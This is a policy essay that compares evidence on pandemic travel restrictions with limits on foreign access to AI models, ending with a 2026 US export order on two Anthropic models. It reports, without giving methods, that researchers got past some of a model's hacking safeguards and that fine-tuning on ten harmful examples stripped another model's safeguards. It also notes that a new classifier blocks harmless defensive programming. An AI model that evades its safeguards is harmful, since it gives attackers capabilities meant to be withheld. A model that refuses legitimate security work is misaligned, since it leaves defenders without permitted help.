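In most of the models, travel restrictions helped. Of the 13 that estimated infections in the community, ten showed reductions of 1.8% to 97.8% and three had mixed results. Eight of nine showed reductions of 18% to 99% in imported or exported cases. Estimated delays ranged from less than a day to 85 days. But Burns and colleagues rated the evidence on all three outcomes as "very low" certainty.

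The rating comes from GRADE, which rates confidence in an estimate, not the size of the effect, as high, moderate, low or very low. The review generally lowered the rating of a body of evidence by one level for each serious problem, so three problems took it from high to very low. Some modelling studies used models with doubtful structures or inputs, or did not properly test how uncertain their results were. Many did not report checking their predictions against outside data. The results also varied so widely that they were compatible with very different effects. A very low rating means that the true effect is likely to differ substantially from the estimates, but it could be larger or smaller.

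The agreement among the 31 models that restrictions help is also weaker support than it seems. A model that assumes travellers carry the virus and that a restriction removes travellers will almost always find some benefit, so the 31 results are not independent observations.

Better models might not narrow the range much, because the true effect varies with R and other circumstances. Burns and colleagues suggest that local transmission and domestic measures explain some of the variation. A particular government could therefore learn little from an average over all the studies.

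The review also excluded studies that could not separate the effects of travel measures from those of other measures. This is the right rule for estimating an added effect, but it tends to exclude places such as New Zealand, where border and domestic controls worked together. The reviewers excluded comparisons across many countries as well, because they considered the risk of bias too high.

### Later reviews and where they agree

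*Evidence of the effectiveness of travel-related measures during the early phase* (Grépin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reviewed studies available by 1 June 2020. Unlike the Cochrane review, it included travel restrictions within countries. Of the 29 studies it found, 26 used models. It concluded that the Wuhan measures had reduced internationally exported cases by 70–80%, and that restrictions worked better when governments imposed them early.

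Their main criticism was that most studies of international restrictions ignored restrictions inside China. Such studies overstate a foreign ban's added effect if they include travellers whom the Wuhan closure had already stopped. One model in the review accounted for the Wuhan measures and estimated that other countries' restrictions on travel from China prevented only a few hundred more exported cases by the end of February 2020.

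A later synthesis by Grépin, Aston and Burns, *Effectiveness of international border control measures during the COVID-19 pandemic*, combined five published reviews that together covered 135 studies. Of these, 43 were observational. Only 12 of the observational studies examined any travel restriction, and none examined a complete border closure on its own. The synthesis found little evidence that most travel restrictions were particularly effective. The early measures against travel from Wuhan were an exception, but their benefit was temporary.

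The most recent of these reviews looks mainly at real-world data. Piper, Hollmann and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of border closures/travel restrictions, screening and/or quarantine*, added 16 studies to earlier reviews, for a total of 109. Many of the new studies covered later periods, when variants were spreading. The certainty of the evidence remained low or very low. Governments had combined so many measures that the reviewers could not isolate the effect of any one type.

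All these reviews find that early restrictions can reduce or delay the spread of a virus between countries. The later ones also find that the benefit fades once the virus is spreading locally. This agreement deserves some trust, but the reviews are not independent. About a third of the 135 studies appear in more than one of the five reviews, and three of the five share authors with the synthesis. Piper and colleagues built directly on the Cochrane review and used much of its method.

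### Closing borders compared with screening and quarantine

Governments can let people travel and still use border measures, such as checking arrivals for symptoms, testing them for the virus, or quarantining them. The table gives some of the main estimates from Burns and colleagues.

| Measure | Evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing or stopping travel | 13 models | Community infections 1.8–97.8% lower in the ten that found a clear reduction |
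| Checking for symptoms or exposure | 9 observational studies | 0–53% of infected travellers found in eight studies, 100% in one |
| Testing for the virus | 5 observational studies | 58–90% of infected travellers found |
| Quarantine | 1 model | Imported cases 55% lower with 7 days, 91% lower with 14 |
| Quarantine and testing | 4 observational studies | 68–92% of infected travellers found |

The first row is not directly comparable with the others, because the number of community infections depends on R and on domestic measures, while the share of infected travellers found depends mostly on the border check. The testing figures may be too high for ordinary travel, because most of the studies followed passengers from evacuation flights and cruise ships. Grépin, Aston and Burns judge that testing alone is unlikely to find more than about half of infected travellers.

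The reviews rate quarantine as the most effective single measure, and more effective when combined with testing. Repeated testing can also allow a shorter quarantine. In four studies of real border programmes, quarantines of seven or eight days and of 14 days both detected about 80–95% of infected travellers when authorities tested people several times. The reviews rate symptom screening as the least effective measure, because many infected people have no symptoms when they cross the border.

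Not all the evidence favours quarantine. Piper and colleagues report that an earlier update, in 2022, did not find that quarantine added anything to other border measures. The studies they added were more favourable, but all those that measured how many cases quarantine found had combined it with testing. The results also depend on compliance, which is less reliable when people quarantine at home unsupervised.

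If quarantine works well, a travel ban can add little. Suppose ten infected people arrive each day and R is 0.8, so that each one who enters the community leads to four local infections in total. Without border measures, they would cause 40 local infections a day. A 14-day quarantine that removes 91% of imported cases would reduce this to 3.6, so even a perfect ban could prevent only 3.6 more. If a seven-day quarantine removes 55%, a perfect ban could prevent another 18.

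The remaining few per cent matter most to a country that has eliminated the virus and returned to normal life, because a single escape from quarantine can start an epidemic there, as happened with Melbourne's quarantine hotels. Such a country may have reason to limit the number of arrivals as well, partly so that its quarantine system can cope.

### What the International Health Regulations require

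The International Health Regulations are binding rules on the spread of disease between countries, and nearly every state is a party to them. They let WHO recommend measures during an international health emergency, but its recommendations are not binding. When WHO declared such an emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, it advised against any restriction on travel or trade. Many governments immediately ignored this advice, and by March almost all had restricted travel. Grépin and colleagues report that only about a quarter of countries restricted travel in the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2014 Ebola outbreak.

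States can depart from WHO's advice without breaking the regulations, because Article 43 allows them to go further under certain conditions (English text in the Dutch official gazette, Officiële Bekendmakingen, *Statuut van de Wereldgezondheidsorganisatije*, 2024). A measure must not restrict travel more than "reasonably available alternatives that would achieve the appropriate level of health protection". The state must base its decision on scientific principles, evidence of a health risk and any relevant WHO advice. If the evidence is insufficient, it may rely on the information available.

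A state that refuses entry to travellers, or delays them for more than 24 hours, must generally report the measure and its health rationale to WHO within 48 hours. It must review the measure within three months. WHO can ask the state to reconsider but cannot order it to stop.

The condition about alternatives is close to a test of whether a travel ban adds protection. A government should not ban travel if quarantine and testing would protect people just as well. But Article 43 does not define the "appropriate" level of protection. A ban that prevents 3.6 infections a day would be hard to justify if a government tolerates some infections, but a government aiming for zero could argue that no weaker measure is enough.

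Weak evidence makes the condition even harder to apply, because when researchers cannot tell how much a ban adds, neither a government nor its critics can show whether it is needed. In *Managing borders during public health emergencies of international concern*, Lee, Grépin and colleagues (2021) considered classifying border measures by whether they complied with the regulations, but dropped the idea, partly because legal scholars still disagreed about what compliance meant. Some critics accused governments of breaking the rules by restricting travel, while others accused them of acting too late or too weakly.

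In 2022, during the pandemic, states proposed more than 300 amendments to the regulations. They adopted a small fraction of these on 1 June 2024 (Habibi, Eccleston-Turner and Burci, *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, 2025). The new text took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. Eleven states, including the United States, rejected the amendments, some only until their parliaments could approve the changes.

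The amendments created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", but changed little about travel restrictions. WHO must now consider, where appropriate, the need to let health workers and people in life-threatening situations travel, and to maintain supply chains. A country harmed by another's restriction could already ask for consultations. It can now do so through WHO's director-general, who may help the two sides reach a solution. The amendments did not change the test for additional measures. They also created a committee on implementation, but it cannot punish countries.

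### The Omicron bans and the cost of reporting

In November 2021, scientists in Botswana and South Africa found the Omicron variant and quickly shared its genome. Many rich countries responded by banning travel from southern Africa, which badly hurt the region's tourism, as *The End of the Beginning?* recounts. Some of the bans also covered neighbouring countries.

On 26 November, when WHO classified Omicron as a variant of concern, at least 23 countries restricted travel. By then, laboratories in 38 countries had collected samples containing the variant, according to *Determining Gaps in Publicly Shared SARS-CoV-2 Genomic Surveillance Data*. But public databases held only 76 Omicron genomes, from three countries. Many of the other governments probably did not know they had the variant. The bans applied to places that had looked for the variant and reported it, while travel continued from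 places that had it but had not reported it.

In the commentary *Travel restrictions and variants of concern* (2022), global health law specialists Meier, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues criticise governments for restricting travel after South Africa had reported openly. They warn that travel bans discourage countries from reporting outbreaks. If they are right, even a ban that helps against the current outbreak may make the next one more dangerous.

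Under the delay formula, a ban that blocks 90% of imported cases delays an epidemic by about ten days when infections double every three days. If the fear of bans leads the next country to report its outbreak ten days later, other governments lose as much time as such a ban would gain them. Bans that delay an epidemic by only a day or two could do net harm even if they discouraged reporting only slightly.

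The penalty is well documented, but its effect on later reporting is a plausible inference. Nobody has measured the size of that effect, and outbreaks that governments chose not to report are hard to count. South Africa reported Omicron even though other countries had already faced bans over earlier variants. A health ministry may have strong reasons to report, such as getting help or warning its own population.

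Governments can reply that they had to act before good evidence existed. *Travel-related control measures to contain the COVID-19 pandemic*, a survey of the early research, notes that officials often have to do so in a fast-moving pandemic. In late November 2021 nobody knew how severe Omicron was or how well vaccines would work against it, and waiting to find out would have delayed any ban and made it less useful. Article 43 allows governments to act on the information available, and Meier and colleagues accept that precaution can justify restrictions under some conditions.

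This reply justifies acting quickly, but not necessarily banning travel from the countries that reported the variant. Governments could have tested and quarantined arrivals from everywhere, which would also have caught infected travellers from countries that had not yet found Omicron. The reply also doesn't justify keeping a ban once the variant is spreading elsewhere. The United Kingdom lifted its ban on 15 December, when Omicron was already dominant there, according to the article *Omicron*.

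### What the pandemic evidence supports together

Epidemic theory, simulations, virus genomes and comparisons between places have different weaknesses, so a conclusion all four support deserves more confidence than any one of them could justify. Theory and simulations are only partly independent, though, because they share many assumptions.

The best-supported conclusion is that strict travel restrictions can greatly reduce imported cases. Simulations of the Wuhan closure and viral genomes from Switzerland both suggest large reductions, although some people would have stopped travelling even without restrictions.

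There is also good evidence that these falls add little once the virus is spreading locally and R is above 1. Theory predicts a delay, and simulations and genome studies usually put it at a few days to a few weeks. The country comparisons are too imprecise to confirm this, but the one that most directly adjusted for domestic lockdowns found no clear benefit from closing borders. A delay can still save lives if it gives people time to get vaccinated.

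Where domestic controls have brought infections close to zero, border controls can add much more safety, but only if they stop nearly every infected arrival. This conclusion rests on theory and the experience of a few places, such as New Zealand, and researchers have not measured the added effect precisely.

The evidence on which border measure to choose is weaker, but it favours quarantine with repeated testing over bans on particular countries. Quarantine can stop most infected arrivals wherever they come from, so it depends less on knowing where a new variant has spread. Such bans depend on having that information early, and governments often got it too late in the Delta and Omicron waves.

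## How far the epidemic reasoning carries over to AI access

During the pandemic, border restrictions helped countries least when the virus was already spreading freely there and most when they had nearly eliminated it. Limits on foreign access to AI models may not follow the same pattern, because misuse of a model differs from a virus in several ways. The table lists the closest counterparts.

| Epidemic | AI access | How well they match |
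|---|---|---|
| Imported case | Foreign use of a model that harms the restricting country | Both bring harm from abroad, but an attacker can cause it without travelling |
| Local transmission | Misuse of the model at home | A border measure directly reaches neither, but misuse does not usually multiply |
| Delay before a local epidemic | Time before an equivalent model is available abroad | Both give time to prepare, but different things determine how long |

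### Where the matches hold

A complete travel ban stops infected people from every country. An American restriction on foreign access covers only American models, so it doesn't stop an attacker in Europe from using a Chinese one. The restriction also limits the export of a tool, whereas a travel ban keeps the danger itself from entering the country.

The match between local transmission and domestic misuse is weaker. One imported case can lead to many local ones, but a criminal who uses a model to write fraudulent emails does not turn the recipients into criminals. Each act of misuse mostly adds to the total harm without causing further misuse, which changes how two of the pandemic results apply to AI access.

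When R is above 1, blocking half of imported cases only delays an epidemic, but blocking half of a model's harmful foreign users would remove about half of the harm such users do with it, if those blocked had no substitute. An imported case matters little once a virus is widespread, partly because the people it would infect are likely to catch the virus from someone else. But a foreign cyberattack on a hospital does damage no matter how many domestic attacks there are that year. The main argument against late travel bans therefore does not count against restrictions on AI access.

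Some attacks do multiply, as infections do. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) describes WannaCry, a malicious program that encrypted files and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. If a model helped someone write such a program, it would hardly matter which country the first infected computer was in. The paper also compares AI threats with COVID-19, because both can spread easily across borders. But it draws a lesson about the failure of uncoordinated national responses, and does not assess whether closing borders or restricting access works.

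The closest parallel between travel bans and limits on AI access is that both can cause delay. A stricter travel ban delays an epidemic for longer, but the delay from an AI restriction ends when someone else offers an equally capable model. That date depends mostly on other developers' research and computing power, so blocking 99% of foreign users instead of 90% does little to postpone it. A restriction may slow rivals who train their own models on the restricted model's answers, but it may also send them paying customers.

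Restrictions on AI access could be better timed than travel bans. Travel bans often began after the virus had crossed the border, whereas a developer can test a model before anyone outside the company uses it. A government could therefore restrict foreign access from the first day, but this works only if the tests find the danger. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, warn that some dangerous capabilities may become apparent only after a model is widely available.

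### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose that foreign users of a model cause F units of harm a year in the country that is considering a restriction. The restriction blocks a share e of these users, and a share s of those it blocks find a substitute. If all of them cause equal harm, the restriction removes

e × F × (1 − s).

All the numbers in the table are invented. In the last two rows, the provider's safeguards have already cut the harm from foreign users from 30 units to 3.

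| Safeguards | Substitutes | F | e | s | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Some | 30 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Weak | Many | 30 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Strong | Some | 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Strong | Many | 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.24 |

Better domestic control leaves less for the border measure to remove, as in an epidemic whose R is below 1. Substitutes also reduce how much a restriction removes. Restricting a poorly protected model removes only 2.4 units if nine in ten blocked users can get the same help elsewhere.

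The share s also changes over time. An average of 0.5 over a year could mean that half of the blocked users find a substitute immediately, or that nobody finds one for six months and then everybody does. The restriction removes 12 units in both cases, but in the second it gives defenders six months in which foreign misuse is 80% lower.

The three quantities are probably not independent. People who can get past strong safeguards are likely to be skilled, so they may also be good at evading a restriction and finding a substitute. With F at 3, e at 0.5 and s at 0.8, the restriction removes only 0.3 of the 3 units. But if the model can do something dangerous that no other model can, s is zero for that kind of attack. Blocking 80% of users then removes 2.4 of the 3 units.

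A restriction can also add harm. In the rows with strong safeguards, the filters prevent 27 units of harm, and 80% of that, or 21.6 units, would have come from users whom the restriction blocks. Some of these users would look for an unfiltered model after a refusal even without the restriction. But if losing access altogether causes another 6% of the 21.6 units to occur through unfiltered models, the restriction adds 1.3 units and removes only 1.2.

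### What a provider's safeguards can reach

The most important difference from the pandemic is that domestic safeguards on a hosted model also cover its foreign users. A country can isolate infected travellers only after they arrive, so isolation reduces the infections that each imported case causes but not the number of imported cases. A provider's filters run on the same computers whether a request comes from Boston or Lagos, so they reduce F before any border restriction applies. A domestic law requiring better filters can therefore reduce attacks from abroad, if the provider uses the same filters for everyone.

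The nearest pandemic equivalent to a provider's checks is a test before departure. In the model by Arino and colleagues, this test did almost nothing because it missed people who had recently caught the virus. A provider has more chances to notice danger because it can check every request, and it can cut off a user whose behaviour becomes suspicious.

Other domestic controls, such as identity checks and prosecution, are harder to apply abroad, so a border restriction could still help against foreign users who get past the filters.

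Neither filters nor access restrictions control weights that have left the provider, whether the developer published them or someone stole them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that users can also bypass the safeguards built into an open-weight model. Protecting weights from theft is a domestic control, and barring foreign customers does not replace it.

AI models are much harder to contain than an outbreak because they are easy to copy. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which a one-gigabit connection can transfer in a little over two hours. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. There is also no reliable way to verify that someone has deleted every copy.

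One published copy of a model's weights can supply everyone who wants the model, while an infected traveller often infects nobody. Keeping weights from spreading therefore requires preventing nearly every leak, much as New Zealand had to stop nearly every infected arrival. Restrictions on hosted access can be useful even if some users evade them, because each blocked user has to find their own workaround.

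Most infected travellers are not trying to infect anyone, but a criminal who loses access to a model has a reason to borrow an account or route requests through another country. The share of users that a restriction blocks may be a poor measure of the harm it prevents. If it stops 95% of ordinary foreign customers but only 40% of criminals, e in the calculation is 0.4.

An attacker, the computer running the AI model and the victim may all be in different countries. Trager, Harack and colleagues point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that deceptive emails written with AI can target people in any country, and that someone could release a biological agent far from where AI helped to design it. A restriction by the victim's country helps only if the attacker depends on a model from that country.

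### The case for buying time

Even a restriction that attackers eventually get around may be worthwhile if it gives others time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues explain why such an interval exists and why it ends. As chips improve and training methods become more efficient, a given amount of money buys a better model each year (their "performance effect"), and a model of a given quality becomes cheaper to train (their "access effect"). The biggest spenders tend to discover a dangerous capability first, and others can reproduce it later.

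The cost can fall quickly. Training a system to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that AI chips doubled their performance per dollar about every two years, and that better methods halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months. Together these trends cut the cost by a factor of about 3.6 a year.

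Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that costs $100 million to train, and the cost of matching it falls at this rate. A rival with $50 million could reproduce the capability after about six and a half months, and a group with $1 million after about three years and seven months. Barnett cites estimates for more recent AI in which better methods alone cut the computing needed by a factor of three to 60 each year. At the fastest of these rates, the group with $1 million would wait just over a year.

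The interval is therefore much longer for a small criminal group than for a rich government or company, as long as each has to train its own model. If the rival with $50 million publishes its weights, the small group also gets the capability after six and a half months. A restriction delays access at most until the first developer with the capability publishes its weights.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the interval an "adaptation buffer". Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, meaning the most capable models at any time, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Any fixed capability becomes cheaper over time, even though the frontier stays expensive, so trying to keep it from everyone forever would require more and more surveillance and would still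 fail. Toner still supports limited efforts to delay its spread, along with better forecasts of which capabilities are coming, because both give society longer to adapt.

Toner suggests using the time to help infrastructure operators improve their security, build defensive software with the best models, and plan for recovery from large attacks. Governments could guard against biological threats by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and improving disease monitoring. These are domestic measures, and many would help against attackers who don't use AI.

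It is uncertain whether defenders can finish such work in time. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimate that widely available models are at most a few months behind the most capable ones. They conclude that governments should prioritise investment in defence, although they accept that restricting access might help in the short run.

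Wilkinson and colleagues report that Microsoft released a repair for the software flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017, but many organisations had not installed it when the attack came in May. One was Britain's National Health Service, where about a third of hospital trusts and similar bodies had files encrypted. The attack cost the service £92 million. With better preparation, those two months could have been enough, since installing an existing repair is much easier than rebuilding an old computer system.

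For some threats, even a long interval may not be enough. Pilz and colleagues note that a very capable model might still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. They suggest that governments may have to limit the spread of the capability itself where attack is much easier than defence. Toner also doubts that adaptation would be enough if several new dangers arrived within a few years.

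The argument for buying time also does not specifically support excluding foreigners. Pilz and colleagues want developers to avoid publishing dangerous weights and to give responsible researchers access first. Such a staged release holds back both domestic and foreign attackers, and it can include trusted defenders abroad. A ban on all foreign users may exclude people who maintain software that the restricting country depends on, which would slow the defensive work that the delay is meant to allow.

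### The case that restrictions move the risk elsewhere

Vinicius Santana Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting access to open-weight models may make people less safe. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, expects that people who lose access will turn to unofficial tools, smuggled chips and providers outside Western regulation. Authorities would then see less of what people do with AI. Countries that cannot afford to train their own models would also become more dependent on foreign companies.

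The evidence that people get around restrictions is fairly good. Gomes cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research company Gartner, in which 69% suspected or had evidence that their organisation's employees were using prohibited AI tools. But the survey covered workplace rules, and most of those employees were probably trying to save time. We can't tell from it how many attackers would evade a national restriction, or whether total harm would rise.

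Pushing users to other models is also more of a concern for hosted models than for the open-weight models Gomes discusses. Someone who leaves a hosted service may switch from a provider that filters requests to one that does not, whereas someone who would have downloaded a model and run it privately was never under a provider's supervision.

Gomes also argues that restricting weights does not address the real weakness, which is that further training can remove a model's safeguards. In an experiment that Gomes cites, researchers used OpenAI's own customisation service to remove a hosted model's safeguards with ten harmful training examples, for less than $0.20. Hosted models are therefore not safe by default, but a provider can check the examples that customers submit, withdraw the service or repair the model for everyone. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this for copies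 that people have already downloaded.

Gomes would prefer to build checks into AI chips. One proposal, FlexHEG, would add a tamper-resistant enclosure and a separate processor to verify that people use a chip according to agreed rules. Gomes accepts that older chips would remain outside such a system for years. The paper's evidence also suggests that checks on data-centre chips would miss the many smaller models that already run on ordinary computers. Such checks would therefore do most to control the largest models.

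Gomes allows that access limits can reduce real risks, particularly from extreme capabilities. This is close to the position of Toner, who rejects permanent restrictions but supports short delays. They still disagree, mainly about s and about where blocked users go. A temporary restriction on a model that is well ahead of all its substitutes can do some good before people find a way around it. If an unfiltered model of similar ability is already available, the restriction prevents little harm and may push some users towards less supervision.

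### Conditional access compared with quarantine

Quarantine let people travel if they first met a condition that made them less dangerous. AI providers could set similar conditions on access, such as verifying customers' identities or giving the most dangerous capabilities only to users with a good reason to use them. Like quarantine, these checks can apply to everyone, whatever their nationality.

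Trager and colleagues propose that an international organisation certify countries whose regulation of civilian AI meets agreed minimum standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods that rely on AI from uncertified ones, and could also stop exporting AI chips and other inputs to them. National regulators would still deal with companies directly. The model comes partly from civil aviation and shipping, where international bodies set standards that national authorities apply.

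This resembles the arrangement among Canada's Atlantic provinces, whose residents could travel freely within the group while most people from elsewhere had to isolate. Certifying countries is less precise than quarantine because it treats everyone in a country alike, even though a certified country may contain criminals and most people in an uncertified one are harmless.

The scheme's main benefit would be to give countries that want to trade a reason to adopt domestic controls, which could reduce harm to everyone. Participating countries could also make enforcing the trade rules a condition of certification, so that none could easily leave enforcement to the others. A travel ban gives other countries some reason to control an outbreak, but governments rarely say in advance what those countries must do to have it lifted.

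The incentive depends on how much an uncertified country would lose. If it can buy good models and chips from another uncertified country, it loses little by being excluded. The scheme would therefore work best if both the United States and China joined. But Wilkinson and colleagues consider a binding agreement between them close to impossible under present conditions. They argue that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through a treaty, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential weights.

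Certification might also avoid a problem with the Omicron travel bans, which penalized the countries that had reported the variant. If a government restricts models whose developers report dangerous capabilities, other developers may test less thoroughly or say less about what they find. Making testing and disclosure conditions of access would reward openness instead. This is an inference from the pandemic, where the bans' effect on reporting was never measured.

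### When precedents mislead

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer finds that none is a perfect guide and the best comparison depends on what kind of AI a government wants to control. Important questions include how dangerous the technology is, how much it costs to develop, and whether it depends on physical things that authorities can monitor.

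Nuclear controls are a useful precedent if dangerous AI remains expensive and depends on specialised chips, because inspectors can track chips somewhat as they track uranium. The comparison misleads if people can build or run dangerous models on ordinary computers. The comparison with travel restrictions has the same problem, because travellers have to pass through airports and border posts, whereas a file of model weights can cross a border without passing any checkpoint.

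Encryption is a closer precedent for model weights. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption products for roughly two decades, until court cases, legislation and commercial pressure largely ended the controls in the late 1990s. Vermeer concludes that the controls probably limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but that motivated users still obtained it, including those who most worried the security agencies. In the calculation, e was therefore high for ordinary users and low for dangerous ones. For this reason, Vermeer warns against policies that depend heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights.

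The encryption precedent is less convincing for hosted models. An encryption program kept working without its maker's help once someone had a copy, but a customer of a hosted model receives only its answers and loses access when the provider closes the account. Evading a restriction on hosted access therefore takes continued effort, and the provider can keep looking for evaders.

But the encryption controls also made the United States less secure. They slowed the adoption of strong encryption at home and led to technical standards that included deliberately weak "export-grade" versions, which left security flaws for years afterwards. Limits on AI access could do similar damage if they kept foreign engineers whose code runs on American computers from using the best tools for finding software flaws.

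## The June 2026 US order restricting foreign access to two AI models

The US order that barred foreigners from two Anthropic models lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June 2026. It resembled a sudden travel ban in some ways, but it also left American users without the models. It ended after Anthropic improved a safeguard that applies to users everywhere.

### From release to return

Anthropic had introduced an earlier version of its Mythos model in April. The model could find unknown software flaws and combine them into working attacks. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic first gave the model to 12 American companies so they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool. This programme, Project Glasswing, later expanded abroad. The government approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. Officials suspected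 one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of links with China. Anthropic cut off the company's access at the government's request, but the dispute damaged trust, and the National Security Agency was pressing for export controls before the next models came out.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with potentially harmful hacking.

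Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies contacted officials as well. At about 1 p.m. on 12 June, according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

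The Commerce Department's letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers that evening. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

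On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The list included more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Lutnick could change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The restrictions on Fable stayed in place. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models.

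| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Public | A small group of partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Approved American institutions |
| From 1 July | Public, with a stricter filter | Approved American institutions, with other partners still waiting |

### The legal basis

The letter relied on two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The department had never before used these grounds to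 require a licence for every foreign person.

The order also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to software was not an export as long as the provider did not hand over technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked that power. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the department withdrew it before the courts had much time to consider the case.

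In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. He said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026).

The choice of legal power limited the order to foreigners, although anyone who used Fable could have tried the method that Amazon found.

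### How dangerous was the flaw?

The administration and Anthropic both accepted that Amazon had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, but they disagreed about how much it exposed. Administration officials said it gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic said it exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

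Officials also blamed the company's response. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks also claimed that the government then issued the order reluctantly (Fortune, 2026). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call gave no details of the problem and that the company never refused to fix anything. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release.

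Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws that Fable had found in Amazon's tests. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small model Haiku 4.5.

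Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this result, but outside experts broadly agreed. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* described the abilities in the report as not cutting-edge "by all accounts". The claim that the flaw gave access to Mythos's full abilities comes from anonymous officials, whereas Anthropic named the models it tested.

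If Anthropic is right, the order could do almost nothing about the specific danger that Amazon demonstrated, because anyone could download Kimi K2.7 and get the same help. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to the department to ask whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and whether it had tested them all against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

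But officials could also have worried that if one method got past part of the safeguards, another might get past all of them and give the public the abilities of Mythos 5. Substitutes for those abilities were much scarcer. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a British and American government test in July of Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model. The test included 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in some browsers. Kimi K3 could not use any of them to run commands of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models did so for about 20 on average. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison is a fair guide to what an attacker would gain by getting past them completely.

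The case for the order therefore depends on how likely such a complete bypass was in June. Anthropic says company, government and independent testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a way to unlock a wide range of hacking abilities and had not found one. It also says someone will probably find one eventually. A government that gave this possibility more weight than Anthropic did could reasonably have wanted a pause, but the danger would have come from American users as well as foreign ones.

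### What ended the order

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. In his announcement, Lutnick attributed the withdrawal of the controls to the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

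The new classifier may have prevented little harm by itself, because the system passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that, in Anthropic's tests, could find the same flaws. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Security professionals had already complained that Fable's safeguards prevented routine defensive work, so the change hinders the people who repair software.

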